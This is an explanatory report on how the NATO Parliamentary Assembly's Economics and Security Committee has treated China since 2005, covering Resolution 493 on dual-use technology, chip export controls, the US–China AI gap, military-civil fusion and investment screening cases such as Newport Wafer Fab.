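# The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's Economics and Security Committee on technology competition with China

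## What the committee is and what it said about China before 2024

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly is a consultative body of legislators from the NATO countries. It was founded in 1955, is institutionally separate from NATO, and cannot instruct governments. It does much of its work through five committees, including the Economics and Security Committee, which deals with trade, investment, energy and industry where these affect defence. The committee has discussed China since at least 2005, when its members mostly discussed it as a fast-growing trading partner that might one day rearm. By 2023 they were asking how far NATO countries could safely depend on China for supplies, and how the United States and Europe should handle artificial intelligence together.

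Members come from national parliaments, and each delegation has to reflect the political balance at home. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* (2021) bar members of a government from being delegates. In 2021 the United States had 36 of the 269 seats, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey and the United Kingdom had 18 each, and the smallest member states had three each. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, and the Canadian NATO Parliamentary Association now puts the membership at more than 280, with around 90 further delegates from associate and observer countries. The committee also addresses advice to the European Union, whose parliament has ten places in the Assembly, with the right to speak but not to vote.

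The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Economics and Security Committee* page cites Article 2 of the North Atlantic Treaty as the reason a military alliance's legislators have an economics committee. Article 2 encourages the Allies to remove conflict from their economic relations and to collaborate. The committee acknowledges on the same page that economic questions are "perhaps not featuring centrally on NATO's agenda".

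The Science and Technology Committee also writes about China, and its work overlaps with that of the Economics and Security Committee. It focuses on research, weapons and the technologies themselves. *Strengthening Alliance S&T Resilience*, a draft by the British legislator Nusrat Ghani (2022), is typical. It treats China as the most pressing source of economic espionage against the Allies, then discusses patents, technical standards and China's progress in AI. It also covers economic dependence, reporting that more than 85% of the world's rare-earth supply came from China, that a single F-35 fighter needed 417 kilograms of rare earths, and that most cutting-edge chip production was in Taiwan and South Korea. The Economics and Security Committee approaches the same dependence through trade rules, investment and the cost of changing suppliers.

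### From draft to resolution

A legislator called the Rapporteur drafts and presents each committee report. Committees choose their subjects each year and hear from experts on them, according to the UK Parliament's *NATO Parliamentary Assembly Committees and other groups*. The Assembly's staff send the draft to delegations at least four weeks before the spring session, where members comment on it.

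At this stage the draft represents only one person's views, as the cover note on Ghani's paper states. The note adds that the contents come from public sources or Assembly meetings, "which are all unclassified". Outsiders can therefore check the sources, but a claim about Chinese espionage or military procurement is only as reliable as the press reports, think-tank papers and official publications behind it.

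The Rapporteur then revises the draft, taking account of the spring comments "in whatever form they deem appropriate". At the autumn meeting, held during the Annual Session, the committee debates the report, votes on amendments, and then adopts, takes note of or rejects the report. Three delegates from three different countries, or the head of one delegation, can propose an amendment. Adoption makes the report the committee's own, and the Assembly publishes only adopted reports. This year's full reports will likewise appear after the Annual Session has adopted them, according to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *ESC policy work 2026*.

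A resolution is a separate and much shorter text. A Rapporteur presents it, the committee approves it, and the full Assembly then votes. Members vote as individuals, and a simple majority is enough, not counting abstentions. A resolution formally states the Assembly's view. The Assembly may address it to governments, parliaments or international organisations, but it does not bind them. The same is true of everything delegates do, since under Article 31 of the rules they act "on their own responsibility".

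A recommendation is slightly stronger than a resolution, because it goes to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, and the Assembly expects a reply. The committee's China texts have been resolutions, including Resolution 493 of 2024 on dual-use technology, so the Council does not have to reply to them. The Assembly's Standing Committee, made up chiefly of one member from each national delegation, is responsible for pressing for their implementation through the Council but cannot compel it.

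### Terms, and the Cold War precedent

Two terms recur in all these texts. *Dual-use technology* means goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. For example, a chip used to train a language model can also process drone footage. An *export control* is a rule that forbids certain exports or requires a licence for them.

*Investment screening* is government review of investments on security grounds. Inward screening covers foreign investment coming in, such as a Chinese company's bid for a European robotics firm, and outward screening covers domestic investment going abroad, such as an American fund's stake in a Chinese AI start-up. *Military-civil fusion* is China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement. It makes export control harder because licensing officers can no longer rely much on a buyer's civilian status.

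NATO countries have coordinated such controls before. From 1950, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) kept shared lists of arms, nuclear items and dual-use goods that its members agreed not to sell freely to the Soviet bloc. The lists also applied to sales to China. By the end, CoCom's 17 members were all the countries then in NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Each government enforced the lists through its own laws, but exceptions required every member's consent, so any member could block another's sale of a listed item.

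CoCom's members were nearly the same as NATO's, but it was an informal body with no treaty and no place in NATO's structure. Clara Riedenstein and Eduardo Castellet Nogués, writing for the think tank CEPA, therefore slightly overstate NATO's role when they call it "the leading force" behind CoCom.

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and is much looser. Its 42 members agree common control lists and tell one another about certain sales and refusals, but each decides alone whether to grant a licence. Russia is a member, though China is not, and because the lists change only by consensus, Russia can block an addition that every NATO country wants. Joint controls on technology for China would therefore have to be rebuilt, and against a harder target, because China, as Riedenstein and Castellet Nogués point out, is a far wealthier rival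 than the Soviet Union was.

### The 2005 debate

Eleven years after CoCom ended, the committee discussed China at a meeting in Ljubljana. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Summary of the meeting of the Economics and Security Committee* (2005) records that Lanxin Xiang, a historian from Geneva, told members that China was not looking for its place in the sun, as Germany had in the 19th century, but wanted to "sit in the shade and work out its domestic problems". Xiang thought war over Taiwan was virtually impossible because the two economies depended so closely on each other.

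In 2005, Hugh Bayley, a British member, asked about the prospects for Chinese invention over the next 20 years. Xiang replied that China's schools did not yet foster the creativity that produces Nobel prize winners. Nobody seems to have pursued the point. By 2025, China's technology was at the centre of the committee's work.

Participants did disagree about arms sales and trade. The European Union had banned arms sales to China in 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, and by 2005 France and Germany wanted to lift the ban while the United States objected. John Boozman, a US congressman and one of the two Co-Rapporteurs on China, said Congress was united against any change. Xiang considered the matter largely symbolic. On trade, Ralph Regula, another American, complained of stolen intellectual property and thought some protectionism might be necessary. The other Co-Rapporteur, Michael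 Gapes of the United Kingdom, disagreed. Russian legislators attended as associate delegates, and the committee accepted an offer from one of them to write a paper on Russia and China for November.

The resolution that followed was a compromise between these positions. Boozman and Bayley, who was standing in as Co-Rapporteur, drafted it in *Forging a Transatlantic Policy Towards China*. The committee later amended the draft, so the draft's wording shows what the two men proposed, not necessarily what the Assembly adopted.

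They began with approval, saying that China's growth was having "a locomotive effect on many developing countries" and that a market-oriented China had become "a more open and pluralist society". They then raised concerns about slow political reform, human rights abuses and patchy compliance with World Trade Organization rules. They also warned that China's rise could shift the balance of power in East Asia, above all if Beijing spent its new wealth on "a massive arms build-up".

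Bayley and Boozman asked governments for "a common arms export strategy towards China", built on proper consultation between Europe and North America. They wanted the Allies to hold that discussion in the North Atlantic Council. They warned that military containment alone would be counterproductive and might produce the aggressive China it was meant to prevent. They also sided with Gapes against Regula in arguing that Western states "cannot rely on protectionist tools" and should respond by becoming more competitive and innovative.

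The draft barely covers technology. It has one clause on product piracy and nothing on semiconductors, dual-use goods or the screening of Chinese investment. The two Co-Rapporteurs even wanted to make Western money and "know-how" available to help China become more open and democratic. The theory was that trade would liberalise China, and most Western governments held some version of it in 2005.

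### From a locomotive to a rival

The committee devoted another full report to China in 2020, and its vocabulary had changed. *China's Belt and Road Initiative* (Tybring-Gjedde, 2020), a General Report dated 21 November 2020, examined the programme of roads, railways, ports, pipelines and digital networks that Xi Jinping had announced in 2013. The report, by the Norwegian legislator Christian Tybring-Gjedde, called China "a strategic rival to the West" and, in the same sentence, an important commercial partner.

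Tybring-Gjedde also listed new dangers. The 2005 draft had raised concerns about what China might buy with its wealth, whereas he warned that ports China built or owned could serve its navy, that opaque loans could trap borrowers in debt, and that the "Digital Silk Road", which included 5G mobile networks, could open the way to espionage. The official summary calls these points "allegations", which is fair, since economists dispute the debt-trap charge in particular.

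The recommendations had changed less than the assessment of the problem. Tybring-Gjedde held that China could not easily be isolated from the world economy and that trying would be very costly for the West. He recommended that Europe and North America agree on a shared approach and offer a more transparent model of investment. Bayley and Boozman had wanted something similar. The obstacle was also the same, as Washington saw the matter in strategic terms and Europe had no united view.

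NATO's leaders first named China in a summit declaration in 2019. In 2020 the Assembly's Political Committee and its Committee on Democracy and Security also wrote reports on China, and the Assembly adopted Resolution 464 on a transatlantic strategy towards China.

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's briefing paper *NATO 2030 Report of the NATO Group of Experts* (2020) compares the Assembly's positions with 138 recommendations that outside experts had just given NATO's Secretary General. It finds the experts' advice on China "in line with" the Assembly's reports. This agreement is weak evidence that the reports influenced NATO, because so many people were reaching the same conclusion at the time. The experts' only explicit mention of the Assembly concerned public communications.

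The committee adopted its next report, *Strategic Trade Challenges* by the Turkish legislator Faik Oztrak, in Madrid in November 2022. Oztrak (2022) wrote that the emergence of "new trading powers and particularly China" had caused new tensions in world trade, and attributed them to disagreement over who should write the rules. The Co-Rapporteurs had hoped in 2005 that China would integrate fully into the existing order, whereas Oztrak described an order whose rules were in dispute. But Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine that year, and Oztrak judged the Russian challenge graver and more immediate. The committee's two resolutions that autumn dealt with corruption and with the economic consequences of the war, not with China.

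The war also changed how members thought about China, because European countries had just seen the consequences of depending on a hostile gas supplier. Harriett Baldwin, a British Rapporteur, warned in 2023 against replacing reliance on Russian energy with reliance on Chinese minerals, wind turbines and solar panels.

Oztrak's second report, on rebuilding transatlantic economic resilience, considered how far to reduce economic ties with China. The debate was between *decoupling* (cutting economic ties altogether) and *de-risking* (reducing dependence only where it is dangerous). According to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *NATO PA weighs Ukraine war's impact on energy and trade* (2023), Oztrak told the committee in Copenhagen that full decoupling would cost far more than isolating Russia had. "A more modest de-risking strategy seems both proper and manageable", Oztrak said, though this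 could change if relations with China got worse.

In 18 years the committee's Rapporteurs never recommended a break with China, but their reasons changed. Bayley and Boozman opposed containment because they thought engagement would make China more open. Oztrak opposed decoupling because of its cost, a much less friendly argument and a less durable one, since costs change. The draft debated in Copenhagen referred to China's "leveraging of its economy for geostrategic gain", while the 2005 text had raised only the possibility that wealth might one day pay for weapons. Industrial policy, meaning state support for chosen industries, had also become a matter for Europe and North America to work out together, whereas the earlier Rapporteurs had told governments to compete and keep their markets open.

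In a passage of the report quoted in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Bolstering NATO's Technological Edge & Economic Resilience*, Oztrak wrote that the United States and the EU "should deepen their dialogue" on emerging technologies like artificial intelligence. The dialogue was to include regulation, competitiveness, defence applications, privacy, trade and the protection of democratic values. The two sides already had a forum for this in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which first met in Pittsburgh in September 2021. In the quoted passage, Oztrak does not say what they should agree on, or whether either should withhold any technology from China. The committee did not turn the proposal into a resolution of its own, and the resolution it debated in Copenhagen was about rebuilding Ukraine.

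## The 2024 report on dual-use technology: semiconductors, AI and export controls

Oztrak had left open which technologies, if any, the Allies should keep from China. Baldwin (2024) gave the committee's answer in *Critical Dual-Use Technologies*, a general report dated 22 November 2024. Three days later, in Montréal, the Assembly adopted Resolution 493 on the same subject.

In the published summary, Baldwin begins by explaining that armed forces increasingly buy technology first developed for civilian customers, whereas defence companies used to invent things that later found civilian buyers. Baldwin sees benefits in this change, because private investors carry much of the early cost and large civilian sales lower unit prices. But it also means that a country whose companies lead in commercial chips or AI gains a military advantage, and China wants to lead in both.

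Baldwin calls reducing reliance on Western technology one of Beijing's "most fundamental ambitions". China adopted a plan in 2014 to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Washington began tightening its chip controls only in 2018, so China would have sought independence without them, though they may have sped up its efforts. Baldwin adds that China still faces considerable barriers, that it uses espionage and heavy state investment as shortcuts, and that it helps Russia obtain restricted Western goods.

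Baldwin wants tighter export controls on the most militarily sensitive technologies, "without relying on blanket protectionism". Baldwin also calls for more money to enforce sanctions, better counter-espionage and, in some cases, secondary sanctions, which punish companies in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned buyer. The Allies should also protect their lead by spending on research and removing obstacles to defence trade among themselves. Baldwin cites two NATO schemes as a start: DIANA, which supports start-ups working on defence problems, and a €1 billion innovation fund.

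### Resolution 493 and the 92% figure

In Resolution 493, the Assembly calls AI a "force multiplier", a military term for anything that lets the same soldiers and weapons achieve more. For example, software that sorts through drone footage lets one analyst watch many more feeds. The Assembly urges Allies to coordinate their export controls and fund enforcement better. It also warns them against overly strict rules, but leaves governments to decide how strict is too strict.

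The resolution sets its threshold for chips at ten nanometres. The number once described the size of a chip's features but is now mostly a label for a generation of manufacturing. The threshold is fairly narrow, since the American rules of 2022 already covered making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below.

The Assembly also states that at least 92% of the world's capacity below ten nanometres is in Taiwan. That figure originated in an April 2021 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, and it describes logic chips (processors, not memory) in 2019. South Korea had the other 8%. The figure was five years old when the Assembly voted, and "at least" was a mistake. In May 2024, six months before the vote, the same two organisations published an update that put Taiwan at 69% and South Korea at 31% in 2022. They expected Taiwan's share to fall to 47% by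 2032 as new American factories opened. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, has since started making advanced chips in Arizona, so today's share may be below 69%. The Assembly's concern is still valid, because a blockade of Taiwan would cut off most of the world's supply.

### How companies make an advanced chip

The first step in making a chip is to design it. Engineers at companies such as Nvidia and AMD use specialised software to arrange tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the chip's arithmetic. American companies lead in both chip design and the software used for it.

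A lithography machine then prints the design by projecting patterned ultraviolet light onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines work at 193 nanometres, and ASML of the Netherlands makes most of them, with some competition from Japan. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines work at 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML makes them. A factory without EUV can get part of the same improvement by exposing each layer several times on a DUV machine, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

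In the fabrication plant, workers and robots etch the printed pattern into the wafer, deposit new material and return the wafer to the lithography machine. They repeat this for dozens of layers over about three months. The etching and deposition tools come mainly from the United States and Japan. TSMC runs the leading plants, followed by Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

In the last step, packaging, the manufacturer cuts up the wafer and, for an AI chip, mounts the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. South Korean companies make most of this memory, and TSMC does much of the advanced packaging in Taiwan.

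No country controls every step of chip production. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses 2023 trade data to show that China and Taiwan were the largest exporters of finished chips, with China specialising in simpler types. Exports of chipmaking equipment came mostly from the United States, the EU and Japan, and China's were minimal. China cannot yet equip its own most advanced factories, so export controls on this equipment may matter more in the long run than controls on chips.

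### Why fewer chips mean less training

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, as the model processes trillions of words or word fragments. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Training takes about 65 days with 16,000 of these chips and more than eight months with 4,000, which leaves the developer behind its competitors.

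The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so the speed of the links between them matters almost as much as the speed of each chip. After training a model, a company needs more chips to serve its users. Export controls make each attempt at training more expensive, but they cannot make it impossible, since a developer can wait longer, use more of a weaker chip or find a more efficient method.

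### American controls from October 2022 to December 2026

Until 2022 Washington mostly restricted sales to named Chinese companies, above all Huawei. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips to all buyers in China. It also extended the foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for goods made abroad with American technology and so allows Washington to restrict sales by Dutch or Taiwanese companies.

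Nvidia responded by cutting the link speed of its controlled chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Bureau closed that gap a year later by also counting a chip's total processing performance. Nvidia then released the H20. In 2024 the Bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 Chinese entities to its list of restricted buyers.

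Enforcement lagged badly in some cases. In July 2025, Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty over sales between 2015 and 2021 to a Chinese military university that had been on the restricted list since 2015. The company paid about $213 million. Such cases support the Assembly's call for better-funded enforcement.

The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls on chip exports to China. In 2025 it first required a licence for Nvidia's H20, then approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 it began to consider applications to export the H200, a much stronger chip, case by case. In July the US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion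 of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November the company announced that it had stopped shipping them.

Nvidia gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting imports. Around 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale deliveries, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. This weakens one argument against controls, that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American suppliers. Beijing seems willing to go without the chips to avoid that dependence, much as Baldwin's account would predict.

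Washington has meanwhile moved to restrict the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains the rule that took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials think chips are diverted to China from those countries. American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement.

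Congress may go further. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that legislators have agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. None of the three bills had become law by 4 December 2026.

### Dutch and Japanese controls, and what the trade data show

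The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. *Balancing the Ledger*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that this should "in principle" keep China from making chips at two and three nanometres. After talks with the United States, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced DUV machines that September.

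Those months of delay after October 2022 matter for interpreting the Joint Research Centre study. Bonnet and colleagues used monthly data from January 2017 to August 2024 on exports of 32 chip-related product types from the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. They compared exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of uncontrolled products to China. If world demand for etching machines rises, for instance, sales to other countries rise too, so the comparison removes that effect.

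American chip exports to China fell by about 21% in the paper's preferred estimate, which is only weakly significant, and by 36% in another that excludes months with no trade. American equipment exports to China did not change significantly, but those from the other six exporters rose by 66.2% on average, or about $11.45 billion above the annual average before the controls. The EU's rose by 139%, Singapore's by 94% and Japan's by 65%. Taiwan's fell by 37.7%, which the paper attributes to its close ties with American chip companies.

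The 66% figure is uncertain because China was subsidising new chip factories in the same years and might have bought many of these machines anyway. Controlling for broad shifts in Chinese demand reduces the estimated increase to about 37% (the coefficient falls from 0.508 to 0.313). The customs codes also do not distinguish the machines that matter most from older models that remained legal to sell. The study does show fairly convincingly that Chinese factories bought a great deal of allied equipment while they could. It suggests that fear of coming Dutch and Japanese controls was part of the reason.

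The study therefore supports what the Assembly asked for in Montréal. When one country announces controls and others copy them nine months later, buyers have a long time to stockpile. The paper also suggests that multilateral coordination may work better, though it does not represent the Commission's position.

Coordination is currently poor. American legislators have proposed the MATCH Act, which would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that allied governments would get 150 days to align their own controls. If the earlier pattern holds, Chinese factories would buy chipmaking equipment during those five months.

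The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The outlet is Chinese state media and has an obvious interest in the dispute, but Dutch reporting also shows opposition to the bill. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the parliament has warned Congress that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead they are supposed to protect. Both legislatures send delegates to the Assembly, which had asked for coordinated controls two years earlier.

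### The EU's licensing system

Of the 32 Allies, 23 belong to the EU and apply its Dual-Use Regulation of 2021. The regulation sets one list of controlled goods for all member states, while national authorities decide on licences. The list mostly follows those of the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar bodies, though the Commission proposed in January 2024 to add items on which those bodies had been slow to decide.

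The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) has the newest figures, which are for 2024. EU member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use trade and refused 487 applications worth €0.2 billion. China was the largest destination, with 25% of the value of individual and general licences, ahead of the United States with 21%. Those two kinds of licence cover only 44% of the total, and the Commission has no precise breakdown by destination for the large global licences that make up most of the rest.

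Companies rarely apply for licences they expect to be refused, and most dual-use goods go to ordinary civilian buyers, so the low refusal rate does not prove that officials approve exports without scrutiny. The enforcement figures are more worrying because reported infringements rose from 192 to 270 in a year, and penalties from 122 to 144, while staff numbers stayed about the same. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but enforcement is not yet as well funded as the Assembly wanted.

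### Two readings of the gap in AI models

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by months rather than years. People on both sides of the export control debate cite this gap.

Supporters of the controls attribute the gap to them. China has capable engineers and plenty of data and money, so the shortage of chips is the most likely thing holding its companies back. McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official, told a congressional hearing that chip and equipment controls were critical to keeping the American lead in AI. When models improve quickly, a lead of a few months can mean a large difference in what they can do.

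Critics answer that a few months is too little to show for four years of controls. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just under the first export-control threshold. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad and trained their models on the outputs of American models, which no control on hardware prevents. The controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

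The size of the gap cannot settle this, because nobody knows how large it would have been without controls, and American companies were ahead before 2022. The gap also reflects large loopholes in the controls. The H800 was legal for a year, and renting chips abroad was largely unrestricted until last month. The gap does rule out the strong claim that controls of this kind can keep China from building advanced AI at all. The weaker claim, that they slow China down and raise its costs, fits the evidence better and is closer to what Baldwin argued.

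### Allies without advanced chips or leading models

Most Allies have little to withhold from China because they make no advanced chips and have no company building a leading AI model. But a chip or machine restricted by American licensing rules can still reach China through any country with weak customs checks, so the Assembly's call to fund enforcement applies to Bulgaria as much as to the Netherlands. The November rule also covers any data centre on these Allies' territory that rents enough computing power to a Chinese company.

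These Allies also cannot spend enough to take the lead. A single leading-edge chip factory costs around $20 billion, twenty times the size of NATO's innovation fund. They are more likely to benefit from Baldwin's recommendations on start-ups, universities and open defence trade, and from having a say in the rules that others write.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted 18 partner countries from licensing for advanced chips and limited computing power for most others. Only 12 of the 18 were in NATO. The other 19 Allies, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states, were in the restricted group with most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it last month.

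## Military-civil fusion and investment screening from 2024 to 2026

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of encouraging companies to sell their civilian technology, such as image-recognition software sold to shopping centres, to the army as well.

China was linking its military and civilian industries before it called the policy "fusion". In the 1980s Deng Xiaoping had arms factories make motorcycles and refrigerators. By the time Hu Jintao began to speak of "fusion" in 2007, the aim was for civilian technology to strengthen the armed forces. Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015. Two years later the Communist Party set up a central commission, chaired by Xi, to direct it. The Central Military Commission decides what the armed forces need, and a state agency known as SASTIND licenses arms makers and oversees defence research. Provinces and cities add their own industrial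 parks and investment funds.

Military-civil fusion covers much more than weapons research. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research group, quotes a description with six strands, including civilian construction, logistics and the mobilisation of society for war. Rules that cover only military use will miss the non-military risks from Chinese technology that the group also points out, such as dependence on Chinese suppliers or the spread of tools for repression.

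### How a civilian supplier reaches the army

Chinese military units advertise many of their needs on public procurement websites. Private companies can bid directly, although they need a licence and security clearance for weapons or secret work. They can also subcontract for the large state-owned defence groups. Universities take part through research grants and joint laboratories. Seven of them, often called the "Seven Sons of National Defence", have had close ties to the arms industry for decades, but SASTIND also has agreements with many ordinary universities.

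Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used those procurement websites to measure how far this has gone. In a 2025 study, they examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, 338 of which won more than one. Nearly three quarters of those 338 reported no state ownership, and most of these private companies were founded after 2010. State-owned groups and defence research institutes were still among the biggest winners.

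More than 1,200 organisations won only one contract each, which makes it harder for Washington to use its list of restricted buyers, because officials cannot easily list a supplier before it has supplied anything. But the study counted contracts rather than their value, and secret purchases do not appear on public websites, so it cannot show how much of China's military AI comes from private companies.

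Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that American officials had overstated the policy. They described fusion as an aspiration often frustrated by bureaucracy, secrecy rules and the state groups' hold on contracts. Many Chinese companies did not want to work with the military, and the policy partly imitated the Pentagon's dealings with Silicon Valley. The procurement data weaken the claim that private companies are shut out. Kania and Laskai's main warning against treating all Chinese technology companies as arms suppliers still holds, because 1,560 organisations are a tiny fraction of those companies.

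Researchers still know little about which components matter most to China's military use of AI. In a study commissioned by the Dutch defence ministry, Romansky, Teer and Plantenga write of a "sparse understanding" of the core technologies behind it. Their study combines a qualitative investigation by a think tank in The Hague with the company Datenna's analysis of open-source data on Chinese industry.

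The committee seems to have discussed the practice of military-civil fusion more than the policy's name. The German Bundestag's published record of the November 2024 meeting does not contain the phrase "military-civil fusion". According to the record, Oztrak, who presented the report in Baldwin's absence, told members that states able to build dual-use technology into their defences would gain on the battlefield and in the economy. The label matters little, and Chinese officials themselves now use it less. The committee approved Baldwin's report with two abstentions and the draft of Resolution 493 unanimously, after voting on 15 amendments.

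### Leakage and the two directions of investment

In Resolution 493, the Assembly lists trade, targeted investment, smuggling and espionage as the ways sensitive technology reaches rivals. Smuggling and espionage are already crimes, so stopping them depends on enforcement. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case over a network's illegal export, or attempted export, of at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China.

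Investment is harder to control than trade in goods because most of it is lawful and welcome. The owner of a chip company can read its designs, hire its engineers and decide where it builds its next factory, without any goods crossing a border. The Assembly therefore asks for rules on investment in both directions, so that Chinese investors cannot buy sensitive know-how and Allied investors do not help to develop it in China.

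The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, screens inward investment. Notification is voluntary for most deals but compulsory for some, including many purchases of stakes in companies whose technology would need a licence to be exported to the buyer's country.

After CFIUS accepts a full notice, it has 45 days for a first review. Officials ask whether the buyer has the intention and ability to cause harm (the threat), what makes the target company exposed (the vulnerability), and what would happen if the buyer exploited that exposure (the consequence). A deal poses little risk if either the threat or the vulnerability is low, as when a hostile buyer acquires a football club or a British buyer acquires a radar company. If doubts remain, CFIUS can investigate for another 45 days, with a 15-day extension in rare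 cases. It often clears a deal on conditions, such as keeping the buyer away from certain laboratories. If no conditions would be enough, the case goes to the president, who has 15 days to decide and is the only person who can formally block the deal.

CFIUS can also reopen completed deals that were never reported to it, including small ones. In January 2026 Donald Trump ordered HieFo to give up chip assets it had bought from the American firm Emcore in 2024 for about $3 million, because a Chinese citizen controlled HieFo.

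### The EU's inward rules

The EU has no equivalent of CFIUS. Its 2019 screening regulation connects national systems without replacing them, and it does not require a country to have a screening law. A government that screens a deal must tell the European Commission and the other member states, which normally have 35 days to comment. The Commission can give an opinion, but the country where the company is based makes the decision.

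Negotiators for the EU's governments and the European Parliament agreed in December 2025 on a replacement for the 2019 investment screening rules. It requires every member state to screen foreign investments, sets a minimum list of sectors that includes chips, AI and quantum technology, and covers purchases by European companies that foreigners control. It has a transition period of about 18 months, so the 2019 rules still govern cases in December 2026.

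National governments kept the final decision on foreign investments, but many members of the European Parliament wanted the Commission to have the last word on those that threaten the whole EU. Their non-binding resolution of 16 June, *Role of trade in strengthening the EU's economic security* (2026), calls this "crucial". They argue that countries compete for foreign money. A government that refuses a Chinese factory loses the jobs, while the harm from approving it may fall on its neighbours, so each government has a reason to be lenient. Governments can answer that the EU treaties leave national security to them, and that their own intelligence services hold the evidence. This competition could plausibly weaken screening, but the resolution gives no example of a deal that a government wrongly approved.

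The same resolution also covers deals in which a large technology company hires an AI start-up's founders and licenses its technology without buying the company, as Microsoft did with the American start-up Inflection in 2024. Because no shares are sold, these deals can escape both merger control and investment screening. The European Parliament asks the Commission to check whether existing law can detect and stop them, and wants screening to cover minority stakes and loans that convert into shares. The best-known deals of this kind have been made by American companies, so this part of the EU's economic security policy is aimed at an ally's companies as much as at China's.

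### Newport Wafer Fab

One case in the United Kingdom, which left the EU's system, went through the full screening process. In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, raised its stake in Newport Wafer Fab in south Wales from 14% to 100%. The factory was the country's largest chip plant.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022, but it let ministers review deals going back to November 2020. In May 2022 they called in Nexperia's purchase of the Newport factory for review, although the national security adviser had reportedly already looked at it and found too little reason to intervene. In November 2022 the business secretary, Grant Shapps, ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory.

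The government feared that Nexperia might resume work at the site on compound semiconductors, which are chips made from materials such as gallium nitride and are useful in radar and power electronics. It also feared that the site would give Nexperia access to the expertise of other chip companies nearby. Nexperia denied posing any threat and eventually sold the plant to Vishay, an American company, for $177 million. The sale closed in March 2024, two years and eight months after the purchase. A forced sale cannot reverse the transfer of any knowledge that engineers gained or shared in that time, which is the main reason for reviewing deals before they close.

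The Newport plant's chips were generations older than those at the ten-nanometre threshold in Resolution 493. That threshold may suit export controls on AI processors, but a government that screened only companies making chips below it would have missed Newport and most chip factories in Europe.

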